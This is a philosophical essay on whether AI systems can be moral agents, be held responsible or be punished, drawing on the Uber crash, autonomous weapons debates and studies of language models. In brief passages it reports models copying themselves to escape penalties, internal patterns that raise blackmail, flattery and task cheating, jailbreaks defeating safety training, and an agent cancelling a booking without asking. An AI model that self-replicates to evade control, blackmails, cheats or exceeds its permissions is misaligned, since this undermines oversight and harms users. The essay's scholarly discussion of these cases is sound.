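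The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in Vasquez's position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for failures of systems they only partly control. Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But it also listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk among the contributing causes. Many people might share the blame for Herzberg's death, but the car had followed its design, with no understanding that killing her was wrong.

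### An atrocity with nobody to try

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a machine that makes its own decisions. An aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Its targeting has not failed, and it has reasons. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that bombing them would frighten other troops. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, but Sparrow argues that in this case they would have nobody to charge:

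1. Armies should not use a kind of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills.
2. The programmers of a truly autonomous weapon are not responsible for what it chooses to do.
3. The officer who sends it into battle is not responsible either.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because only something we could punish can be responsible, and we cannot punish what cannot suffer.
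5. So armies should not use truly autonomous weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemy soldiers, we treat them like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them and why. In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley (2023) explains that the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller propose a different test. They would allow such weapons if these put civilians at less risk than human armies do and kept that risk as low as technology allows. When a well-built bridge collapses in a storm far worse than anyone could reasonably have planned for, there may be nobody to blame.

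Cogley objects that an unusually well-trained battalion could pass the same test, and we would still want to know whether a member who committed a war crime deserved punishment. That is true, but it doesn't show that having somebody to punish matters more than saving lives. Suppose human troops would wrongly kill a hundred villagers and could all be tried for it, while machines would wrongly kill ten and nobody could be tried. Most of the villagers would presumably choose the machines. Sparrow could answer that respect is not a matter of numbers, but choosing human troops for that reason would mean ninety more villagers were wrongly killed.

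### Parents, officers and child soldiers

Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not blame for what their children do after leaving home. He also thinks that the more a weapon really chooses its target, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice. An officer who orders an artillery strike accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but that case is different because a shell doesn't choose its target. Sparrow's claims about the programmers and the officer both rest on the principle that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does.

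That principle is too strong. A woman who hires a contract killer is responsible for the murder even though the killer chose to commit it. International law can also hold commanders responsible for their troops' crimes if the commanders should have known about the crimes and did nothing. Parents are a poor comparison because their children grow up and become responsible for themselves, which Sparrow says the weapon cannot do.

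Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is better. Children in battle make decisions that their officers do not fully control, and they are too young to be held fully responsible for what they do. Few people would excuse the officers, though. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. He was not convicted of what the children did in battle, which supports Sparrow up to a point. But the case also shows that someone can be to blame for sending out fighters who cannot answer for themselves.

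An officer who knows that a weapon may well bomb prisoners is reckless to use it. The case is harder when the risk was remote and everyone took proper care. Cogley describes a machine whose commander sends it only on reconnaissance. It comes under fire, shoots back, and keeps shooting when the enemy try to surrender. The commander and programmers may well be blameless, in which case either the machine did wrong or nobody did.

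Sparrow allows that an intelligent machine might have something like desires, which we could frustrate by docking its wages, locking it up, or sending electric shocks through its damage sensors. But Sparrow counts this as punishment only if the machine suffers in a way that could move us. If the machine later proved innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it something. Sparrow doubts any machine will meet this standard. If one did, there would be little point in sending it to war instead of a soldier, because its death would matter as much as a soldier's.

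Child soldiers do not support this part of the argument, because they can suffer. Sparrow says we should not punish them because they do not fully understand what they have done, whereas a machine might understand what it had done but be unable to suffer. Owing compensation also does not always depend on sympathy. A court that fined the wrong company would owe it a refund, though nobody would feel sorry for it.

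Sparrow's requirement fits a retributive view of punishment better than a communicative one, where it matters more whether the machine could understand the blame. Even a retributivist could say that the machine deserves punishment but escapes it, like a murderer who dies before the police find him.

### Two gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its makers and users may lack the knowledge and control that would make it fair to blame them for what it does. In 2016 John Danaher described a different problem, which he called the "retribution gap". When something terrible happens, people want to see a guilty party suffer, but if a machine caused the harm, they may find nobody who deserves to suffer for it.

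Suppose a hospital robot learns a new way of lifting patients that nobody could have foreseen, and breaks a man's neck. The manufacturer explains what happened, withdraws the robot and pays his widow generously. Nobody was at fault, but the manufacturer has answered for his death, which removes much of what is troubling about a responsibility gap. The widow may still want someone to suffer for it. Danaher worries that people in her position will look for scapegoats, but also sees an opportunity for those who think we should give up retribution.

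Some scholars doubt that these gaps are serious, and *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) summarises several of their objections. Deborah Johnson argues that a responsibility gap will arise only if designers let it, because they could accept responsibility for what they make. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who choose to use a system they neither understand nor control are responsible for that choice. Steven Kraaijeveld thinks people can restrain their wish for retribution.

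In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that some beings might be able to act wrongly without being responsible for it. This offers a way to distinguish a responsibility gap from an ordinary accident. If Sparrow's aircraft is such a being, it has wronged the soldiers and nobody is to blame, which is a responsibility gap. If it cannot act wrongly at all, their deaths are more like those in the bridge collapse. We would need to know more about the aircraft before accepting the first description, though talk of what it "chose" makes that description tempting.

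### Machine guilt

Cogley thinks that future military robots could be responsible for their mistakes and that we could have reason to punish them. A useful robot would have to distinguish soldiers from civilians. It would sometimes get this wrong, so its engineers would want it to learn from criticism. It would do this through "machine guilt", a state in which it would represent what it had done as wrong, represent how serious the wrong was, and revise its future choices. The robot would feel nothing, but it could tell its critics that it accepted the fault and was changing. Since blame is partly meant to produce this response, Cogley concludes that the robot could deserve blame.

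Cogley concedes that punishment normally has to harm somebody, and uses the term "punishment*" for doing the same things to a robot that can't be seriously harmed. Disabling a robot could still express condemnation, and a lesser penalty could teach it not to repeat the act. A robot would not need the pain of guilt to learn from punishment, though people may. Cogley answers the complaint that the robot hasn't suffered by saying that we shouldn't be proud of wanting to see suffering for its own sake.

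A retributivist will not accept that answer, but there is also a problem for people who value punishment only for its effects. Ordinary learning programs already adjust to their mistakes, but nobody thinks a spam filter has accepted fault when it adjusts after someone moves a message out of the junk folder. To have anything like guilt, the robot would have to represent bombing prisoners as wrong, not just as something people complain about. If it had learned only to avoid complaints, it might still bomb prisoners where there were no witnesses.

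Cogley also expects these robots to have narrow abilities, like a program that plays Go but cannot play chess. Such a robot might reliably recognise a white flag, but it is harder to see how it could understand why it must spare the people waving one if it knew nothing about fear, trust or what people lose by dying.

At the end of the article, Cogley grants that engineers could make a robot revise its choices as soon as somebody told it that it had done wrong, which would make punishment unnecessary. Bryson's objection to programmed aversions also applies, since whoever controlled the robot could switch off its machine guilt. Such a robot might still deserve blame, but we would have little reason to penalise it as well.

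### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders's 2004 proposal that we could censure a misbehaving program relies on a less demanding kind of moral agency. According to Véliz's *Moral zombies* (2021), they consider an agent morally accountable for a good or evil action if it is the source of that action, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states, such as meaning to do what it did. They called a search-and-rescue dog a moral agent because it is the source of something good.

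In Floridi and Sanders's terms, Uber's car could be called accountable for Herzberg's death but not responsible for it. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept its record of an object's movements when the classification changed, and braked hard even if this could only soften a collision. Floridi and Sanders would count these changes as censure. Their approach has the practical advantage that people can correct the source of a harm without first settling whom to blame. The NTSB already works in much this way, since its job is to find causes, not to assign fault.

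But the NTSB does this without calling anything a moral agent. Investigators may also trace a crash to a worn brake pad, and nobody holds the brake pad accountable. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a brake pad, unlike their artificial agents, does not act on its own or adapt to its surroundings. Véliz objects that acting and adapting are not enough, because calling something a moral agent already means that we can judge it as responsible. The disagreement is partly about words, but "accountable" ordinarily suggests someone who can give an account, as Uber could for Herzberg's death and the car could not.

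### Véliz on moral zombies

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz imagines a moral zombie, which would give to charity or insult people without ever feeling sympathy or remorse, and thinks that today's algorithms are a partial version of it. The argument that neither can be a moral agent goes roughly as follows:

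1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for moral reasons, one has to value something, such as other people's welfare.
3. A being that cannot feel pleasure or pain cannot value anything.
4. So a being that cannot feel pleasure or pain is not a moral agent.

Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says that her aching arms are only an instruction to the robot, not a reason to help, because it has no wish to relieve them and no idea what aching arms are like. People who think of hurting somebody may flinch because they remember being hurt, while a machine can only have a list of "values" with numbers attached. Véliz therefore thinks that punishing a robot would be "mere staging", since locking it in a cell deprives it of freedom, which it does not value.

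Véliz also says that people can only reprogram an algorithm, not persuade it with reasons. This no longer describes how machines behave, since people now routinely get a program to change its plan by explaining what is wrong with the plan. But a program could respond to such explanations and still value nothing, so the claim about feeling needs a separate answer.

People born unable to feel physical pain make that claim harder to defend. Véliz writes that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires "experiential knowledge of pain". Taken strictly, this would exclude them, even though they know that drilling a tooth hurts. Elsewhere Véliz requires only that a person know what some pleasures and pains are like, which is how a man can sympathise with a woman in labour. The French shop assistant who grieved for her brother would meet this requirement. But if she can come to understand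 toothache from her grief and what other people tell her, one may wonder why she needed to start from a feeling.

### Semler on agency without consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Semler argues that a being without any experiences could have four abilities that a moral agent needs. Véliz was one of Semler's thesis supervisors.

Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and a teacher can want a pen for the whiteboard without feeling a desire for it. A moral agent also needs moral concepts. A being that had never felt pain could still know what causes it, how it affects people and that they want it to stop. Semler thinks this gives the being enough of a concept of pain to have obligations.

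Responding to moral reasons involves noticing them, weighing them and changing what one does because of them. Suppose a man can take a quick route home, on which he would injure a bystander, or a slow one, on which he would hurt no one. He could notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the quick route and take the slow one without feeling anything. Moral understanding involves being able to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, restate it in one's own words and apply it to a new case. Semler finds nothing in these abilities that requires consciousness.

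These examples come from the lives of conscious people, which weakens them. The teacher may not feel her desire for a pen, but she wants the pen for a lesson she cares about, and she might care about nothing if nothing had ever felt good or bad to her. Semler acknowledges that the conclusion is partly speculative, because nobody has yet found a being that has moral understanding but no consciousness. Semler wants those who think consciousness is necessary to say what it contributes.

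Knowing some suffering from the inside might let us imagine the rest. Semler doubts this because having been sad does not tell someone what depression is like, and we know it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we cannot imagine how it feels. But we do know what it is for something to hurt, which may be why an octopus's suffering seems important to us. A being that had never minded anything could learn that octopuses and thermostats both react to heat, but somebody would have to tell it that only the octopus's reaction matters morally. It might learn to apply the distinction correctly without understanding why it matters.

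Semler and Véliz also mean different things by caring about something. For Semler, a desire is roughly a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, so a machine without feelings could want people to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since satisfying them would bring it no pleasure. Véliz would say that this machine pursues people's welfare without valuing it, as a chess program pursues checkmate. Semler's agent would be far more sophisticated than a chess program, but it is not obvious which of its extra abilities would make it care about what it pursues.

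If Semler is right, Sparrow's fourth premise is false. An aircraft that understood why it must not bomb prisoners, and bombed them anyway, would be to blame even if it could not suffer. There would be no responsibility gap, but there would still be a retribution gap, because the aircraft could not suffer as people wanted it to. Such a machine might also be a moral agent without moral status, like the company that Björnsson and Hess imagined, whereas Véliz assumes that every moral agent has moral status. Semler denies that existing artificial intelligence systems are moral agents, so this argument does not make Uber's car one.

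### What people want from punishing a machine

People sometimes blame machines. Cogley cites a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie, controlled by a hidden experimenter, judged a game. Players had to find a certain number of objects to win, and the researchers made sure that everyone found enough. Robovie then insisted that they had found too few. Many players argued with it, and 65% afterwards held it at least partly accountable, though none of them would have held a vending machine accountable.

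Lima and colleagues asked about punishment directly. They recruited 3,315 people in the United States and gave each a story about harm in medicine or war. The one who caused it was a human, a robot or a computer program, acting either alone or under supervision. Participants rated the wrongdoer on four-point scales, and these are the averages, with 0 as the lowest possible score and 3 as the highest:

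| | Human | Robot or program |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 2.34 | 1.48 |
| Deserving of punishment | 2.41 | 1.42 |
| Aware of what it was doing | 1.92 | 0.54 |

So participants wanted to punish machines less than humans, but still clearly wanted to punish them, even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. They also doubted that punishment would work. On scales from −2 to 2, their average rating was −0.89 for the idea that punishing a machine would achieve retribution and −0.75 for the idea that it would deter the machine. They also opposed letting machines own property (−0.96), which would leave machines with nothing to pay fines with. A further study of 244 people, chosen to resemble the population, gave similar results.

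The wish to punish machines was correlated with belief in deterrence (0.34) and retribution (0.28), but hardly at all with belief in reform (−0.02). This counts against the idea that participants used "punish" to mean something like "repair". They did think that machines could learn from their wrongs (0.55), however, and Lima and colleagues suggest that reform may be what people want. It is also easy to give a machine one or two points out of three in a questionnaire, and many participants gave it none. We can't tell from the average how much anyone would sacrifice to see a machine punished.

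Another experiment suggests that some people would accept a small loss to punish a machine. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes a study in which a computer program divided money unfairly. Angry participants gave up some of their own share so that the program would get less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. The penalty therefore could not affect the program in the way they wanted.

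Eng and Yam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, tested whether punishing a machine leaves people feeling that justice has been done. In a pilot study, people judged that machines could do wrong and punished them for it. In the next study, people felt less satisfied after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. Two further studies replicated only some of these findings. Eng and Yam then examined whether the difference arises because punishment normally sends a message or because it makes someone suffer. They conclude that punishing machines does not consistently restore a sense of justice the way punishing humans does.

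Ying Hu argues in *Robot Criminals* that if a robot can make moral decisions and explain its reasons, calling it a criminal could condemn what it did and ease its victims' distress. But if victims find little satisfaction in punishing a robot, a trial will do less for them than Hu hopes. It might even leave them looking for somebody else to punish. Eng and Yam ran an additional study to explore whether people whose wish to punish is frustrated turn on innocent bystanders. Condemning the robot might still be worthwhile, just as hanging a model of the horse at Bondy may have reassured the public.

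The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch prefer to name a human in advance who will be liable for a machine's crimes. Ungless and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy victims who blame the machine itself, though it would at least tell them whom to sue. But a person who agreed to take the blame for a machine would not become guilty of what it did, any more than a father who pays his son's fine becomes guilty of speeding. A court could fairly punish that person only for their own failures, as Vasquez was punished for not watching the road.

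## Language models: fluent speakers with no living body

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of human writing to predict text. Its output depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) describe two stages of training in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The model first learns to continue stories, conversations and news articles. Its developers then train it to write the replies of a helpful assistant, much as a novelist writes lines for a character. The resulting model can discuss murder in several languages but has no body to keep alive, so it is roughly the opposite of the sow of Falaise, who had a life to lose but no language.

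If a language model could do wrong, moral agents would not need living bodies. Aquinas's demons would show this too, but only if demons are possible, whereas language models exist. If no language model can do wrong, moral agency could still require language, because that requirement doesn't imply that everything with a language is a moral agent.

Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding anything. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites a reply by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. A traveller who wants to get from Prague to Toronto needs accurate beliefs about where those cities are, and a program trained to predict text about such journeys may need something similar. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that some units inside language models encode places and dates. This is evidence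 against the parrot comparison, though a program could represent the world accurately and still not understand why keeping a promise matters.

### A body that need not be alive

In *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability* (2026), Hu and Rong argue that nobody can hold a machine to account unless it has a body, but they don't mean a living one. They start from the Uber crash in Tempe, after which the driver got a criminal record and the car's software "received nothing". A penalty works, they argue, only if it makes a lasting difference to whatever produces the offender's future behaviour. They call a signal that does this "pain", whether or not it hurts, and they call anything that can receive it a "body". Such a body has to meet four conditions, and they think that current AI agents, which are language models equipped to act as well as talk, meet none of them:

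| Condition | What it requires | Why Hu and Rong think current agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A distinct thing for the penalty to fall on | Users can easily talk a model out of its trained character |
| Accumulation | A lasting place where consequences build up | People can clear, edit or move an agent's memory |
| Consolidation | A way for one episode to become a permanent change | The weights stay the same once the model is in use |
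| Response | Future conduct that depends on that change | If someone deletes the text about a penalty, its effect goes too |

A long-running program could in principle meet all four. A metal shell would not help, because someone could replace the software inside it, leaving nothing that had learned from the penalty. So Hu and Rong keep part of what Rand and Jonas wanted from a living body: what happens to a being should affect what it does next. But they don't require the being to be alive.

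Their best evidence that knowing about a consequence is not enough is a 1994 study by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues of patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The patients played a card game in which some decks lost money in the long run. They could explain which choices were risky and what would follow, but they kept making them. Similarly, a language model may be able to describe prison in detail without the description influencing its choices.

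The evidence about boundaries is weaker. Hu and Rong cite a 2025 study in which simple attacks got past the safety training of leading models every time. This shows that the models were easy to fool, but a person who falls for every phone scam still has a boundary.

Hu and Rong also claim that all the main theories of punishment need the four conditions, which is too strong even by their own account. They concede that confinement can work on something that barely learns, and that retribution may need only the first two conditions. Retributivists who favour the death penalty, for example, do not aim to reform the murderer.

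### Agents that keep notes

The claim that current agents meet none of the conditions is also doubtful, because many now keep memories. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) describe systems such as Claude Code and Codex, in which a language model works inside software that lets it plan, use tools and recall information over long periods.

Suppose such an agent arranges a woman's travel and cancels her hotel without asking. She is furious, and the agent writes in its notes that it must check with her before cancelling anything. A month later it reads the notes and checks with her. The agent has stored a consequence of its action, and this has changed what it does, although its weights have not changed.

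Hu and Rong answer that such a memory is detachable, so the change is not in the part that produces the behaviour. But they also describe an agent as a composite of weights, instructions, tools, memory and credentials. If the memory is part of the agent, a change in the memory is a change in the agent. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a forgetful man called Otto, who writes down everything he needs to know, has beliefs that are partly in his notebook. Anyone who accepts this should find it easier to accept that the travel agent's memory is part of the agent.

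The stronger objection is that the agent's owner can delete the line whenever it becomes inconvenient. The owner can also restore the agent to an earlier state. Otto could lose his notebook, but his employer could not restore him in this way. So agents with memories seem to meet the last three conditions loosely, and only for as long as their owners allow it. It is unclear whether they meet the first, since two agents can share one memory.

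It's also unclear whether a wrongdoer has to meet these conditions. An illness might leave a man with his earlier memories but unable to form new ones. If he knowingly takes another passenger's wallet on a train, he will have forgotten the theft by the time a court sentences him, and a day later he will have forgotten the sentence. Punishing him would be largely futile, but he still stole the wallet. Hu and Rong could accept this, since their subject is accountability, and they leave open whether a machine that met their conditions would be conscious or have moral status.

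### Copies, resets and Locke

Punishment normally falls on the person who did wrong. John Locke, in the 1694 edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, called "person" a forensic term, meaning that we need it to decide who should answer for what. On his view, a defendant is the same person as the thief, roughly, because she is conscious of having committed the theft, and having the same body is neither necessary nor sufficient.

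Copying causes trouble for this theory, even though the theory looks convenient for beings without bodies. Suppose that at noon a bank's agent moves a customer's savings to the wrong account, against its instructions. At one o'clock an engineer copies the agent and its memory onto a second computer. Both agents now have the same record of making the transfer, so by Locke's test each did it. But the engineer could delete one and leave the other running, so they are two agents, and they cannot both be identical to the one that acted at noon. Hu and Rong take this point from Derek Parfit, who stressed in 1984 that identity holds only between a thing and itself.

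Resetting causes the opposite problem. At two o'clock the engineer restores the version of the agent that she saved that morning. It has no record of the transfer, so by Locke's test it is innocent, although it has the same weights and might well make the same transfer again. Locke considered the case of a man who can't remember what he did when drunk. He thought courts punish such a man because they can't tell whether he has really forgotten, but the bank could use its logs to prove that the agent has.

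Parfit thought that identity matters less than we suppose, and that someone might deserve less punishment if little of his earlier psychology survived. On this view, both copies of the agent could inherit the blame. But if the engineer had made a thousand copies, it would be strange to punish all of them for a single transfer. An agent might also copy itself to escape a penalty. Hu and Rong cite a 2024 study in which two models replicated themselves in 50% and 90% of trials.

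These are mainly difficulties about what to do after a wrong. If someone duplicated a burglar the morning after a burglary, the police would not know which man to arrest, but the burglary would still have been wrong. Copying is a more basic problem if it is unclear what acted in the first place. A popular model may be holding thousands of conversations at once, all with the same weights, and each may end within minutes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think something so brief could perhaps have feelings, but that it is much less clear whether it could be a person, because a person exercises a sense of justice over a whole life.

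### Penalties, threats and punishments

Developers sometimes say they punish a model during training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, another program scores it, and the training process adjusts the weights to make low-scoring answers less likely. This resembles punishment in the psychologist's sense, but a rat avoids a lever that shocks it because it dislikes the shock. Training changes the weights directly, whether or not the model dislikes anything, which is more like giving a thief a drug that removes his urge to steal than sending him to prison.

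A threat in a prompt, the text that someone gives the model to respond to, does not change the model's weights. It may still affect the response, because the model has learned to continue texts such as stories and emails, in which people often react to threats. If someone deletes the threat from the prompt, no trace of it remains in the model.

The bank could use either method on the agent that moved the savings. It could train the next version to make fewer such transfers, or add a line to the agent's instructions saying that another mistake will get it shut down, but neither would be punishment. If the bank instead told the agent that it had done wrong, and for that reason took away its access to customers' accounts for a month, this would look more like punishment, but only if losing access were a burden to the agent. Otherwise the bank would just be taking a precaution.

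### Whether threats work

Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, has said that models tend to do better if people threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*. They gave five models 198 very hard science questions and 100 engineering questions, and asked each question 25 times under each of nine conditions. In one condition they added nothing to the question. In others they threatened to punch the model, shut it down, report it to HR or kick a puppy, or they offered it a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars.

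Overall, the threats and tips made no meaningful difference. The clearest exception was a prompt about earning money for a mother's cancer treatment, which raised one model's score on the engineering questions by nearly 10 percentage points. The email threatening shutdown made two models do worse because they often discussed the email and neglected the question.

On individual questions, accuracy rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35. Some of these swings are probably due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 answers will differ by 36 points or more in about 1.5% of comparisons. The science questions alone allowed almost 8,000 comparisons with the condition without threats.

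The study is good evidence against threatening a model to get better answers. It is weaker evidence on whether a model minds threats, because more effort might not have improved the answers. Threatening to punch a student who has never studied chemistry won't help her pass the exam. The threats were also hard to take seriously, since nobody can punch a program. A better test would threaten to take away something the model could lose and check whether the model gave up something else to keep it.

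### Points and pain

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) came closer to this in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*. They adapted a method from animal research. Animals may put up with more cold to reach better food, and this is some evidence that they feel pleasure and discomfort, because they seem to weigh one against the other.

The researchers told nine models, all now superseded, to choose 1, 2 or 3 and score as many points as possible. Choosing 3 earned the most points but would supposedly cause "a momentary feeling of pain". The researchers described the pain's intensity either with a number from 1 to 10 or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", and ran each version 50 times. When they didn't mention pain, every model chose 3 every time.

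On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was slight and mostly avoided it once the pain passed some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 put avoiding pain first, however mild it was. Command R+, however, went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating", and Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78% of runs when the pain was "extremely intense" but in only 8% when it was "excruciating".

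As far as anyone knows, no model felt pain when it chose 3; the researchers had only written that it would. Someone answering the same prompt for a character in a novel would also give up a point to spare the character agony. Keeling and colleagues say they did not design a test of sentience, and conclude only that some models may represent in fine detail how pain and pleasure motivate people.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extends the experiment to rewards and penalties that do not use the words "pain" and "pleasure". This is sensible because human writing is full of people avoiding pain, and a model could learn to do the same from it. But people also write about losing jobs, freedom and loved ones, so it is hard to think of a penalty that a model could not have learned to avoid in the same way.

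### Emotion concepts inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of their company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of relying on its answers. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of activity that went with each emotion. The patterns did not depend only on emotional words, since they also changed when the researchers raised the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller from safe to dangerous.

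They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. This is somewhat encouraging, but Carl, the imagined swindler who feels no guilt, could have produced the same ranking if he wanted to make a good impression.

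The researchers then artificially strengthened one emotion's pattern while the model processed the description of an activity, and the results are harder to explain as mimicry. Strengthening "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities started with equal scores, the model would choose the one whose score had changed about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile". Some of the patterns also affected how often the model used blackmail, flattered users or cheated on tasks.

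So these patterns influence what the model does, as emotions influence what people do. Sofroniew and colleagues call them "functional emotions" and say they do not imply that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly describes the findings as evidence of emotion *concepts* rather than complete artificial emotions. A novelist writing a jealous husband needs a concept of jealousy, which shapes his lines, but she need not be jealous herself.

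The pattern for "guilty" illustrates the difference. One of the messages used to check it came from a user who felt terrible about forgetting their mother's birthday, so any guilt there was the user's. The model tracks its own side of a conversation separately from the other speaker's, so the pattern might also become active over something the model itself had done. But human guilt can last for weeks after a conversation ends, and the researchers found no sign of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity, although the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation.

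Hu and Rong suggest that developers could build on these patterns by linking them to outside penalties and letting the model learn permanently from the result. A penalty might then have a lasting effect on a machine. They admit that this is close to unknowingly creating beings that can suffer, which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has warned against. The method would be a new kind of training, but if the patterns involve feeling, it would also hurt the model, and the developers would owe it a good reason for doing so.

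### Agents, persons and things that matter

Véliz and Semler disagree about whether a moral agent has to be conscious. Another dispute is whether an agent without feelings would have any moral status.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine without feelings could be a person with claims on the rest of us. They rely on the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that two "moral powers" make someone a full member of society: a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that neither power requires feeling anything. They don't think current systems have these powers, and they say developers would have to build them into future ones deliberately.

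Some object that what matters is whether a machine can suffer. One reply is that we owe people much more than pleasant feelings. That is true, since a doctor who kept a man blissfully drugged and made all his decisions for him would wrong him however good he felt. But it doesn't follow that feelings are dispensable. Part of what makes this treatment so bad may be that the man would mind it if his head were clear, and a machine that could never mind anything might have no such complaint.

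They also deny that artificial persons should have exactly the same rights as human ones, because the two would differ in what makes them the same person over time and in what they need to continue existing. Voting, for example, would work very differently for someone who could make a million copies of herself the night before an election.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about moral status in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They think a future machine without consciousness might be a moral agent in a limited sense. Their example is a toaster that turns on a warning light because it has worked out that it has a duty to warn people, though they add that a real candidate would need to handle a wide range of unfamiliar situations. But nobody could owe this machine anything for its own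 sake, because it could not consciously register that its interests had been frustrated. Like the imagined company Acme, it would be a moral agent but not a moral patient.

Formosa and colleagues deny that current systems are agents at all. One of their reasons, that language models cannot learn from experience as it happens, no longer holds for systems that keep notes. Another is that a model's values come from its training, which they compare to growing up under oppression. But most people's first values come from their parents, and we don't excuse adults for that reason, because adults can reconsider what they were taught. The comparison therefore depends on whether a model can revise its values. A model can write a good criticism of its values during a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change its weights.

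List, who also wrote on group agency with Pettit, asks only whether an AI system could have free will. He requires that it act on goals, have alternatives to choose from, and control its actions, meaning that what it does depends on its goals. A man who raises his hand to vote yes controls that action because he would have kept his hand down if he had intended to vote no. List thinks we should credit a machine with free will if that best explains its behaviour, and that the free will belongs to the whole system, not to the computer that runs it. He does not claim that any current system qualifies. Even if one did, that would not make it a moral agent. A dog that chooses the sofa over its basket might also have free will in this sense, but a moral agent must be able to understand when what it is doing is wrong.

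### Companies run by AI

Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed in 2026 that the law should recognise "algorithmic corporations", owned by people and run by AI systems. Hu and Rong discuss the proposal at length. Each corporation would be publicly registered and own property, so a court would at least know whom to fine. The AI systems would need the corporation's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid fines. Badly run corporations would lose out to better ones.

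This addresses the problem of copying, because an agent that makes a thousand copies of itself does not multiply its money. Hu and Rong object that a fine would fall on the company and teach nothing to the systems that made its decisions. Bankruptcy would teach them nothing either, since it only removes the company. They also doubt that an AI system would care about the company's money if it could leave and start again elsewhere.

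The last objection is the most serious. A human manager can also resign and find another job, but her reputation follows her, and a court can send her to prison. An AI manager might leave under a new name with no history. The objection about teaching matters less if the aim is only to prevent harm. Restaurants that poison their customers tend to close, which makes people safer whether or not the cooks have learned anything, although closing a restaurant is not the same as punishing the cook.

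### Giving an account

Accountability involves more than penalties. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) adopts a three-phase description in which someone explains what they did, others question the explanation, and the others then decide whether to impose a sanction. Donald Lang could not take part in the first two phases, although the state could lock him up. A language model can explain itself at length and answer questions, but it is doubtful that any sanction would burden it. Its explanation may also be wrong about why it acted, as people's explanations often are.

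So far, people with a complaint about a machine have sought redress from its owner. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused because its actual policy ruled out claims after travel.

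In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

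Hu and Rong treat the case as an example of a penalty that falls on the wrong party, since the airline paid for a statement that its language model made up. But the airline could fix the fault, and had told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Rivers didn't say in the decision that the chatbot was a language model, because Air Canada gave no information about how it worked, and didn't have to consider whether a more capable program could do wrong. A travel agency would also have to answer for a clerk who gave false information, even though the clerk is a moral agent.

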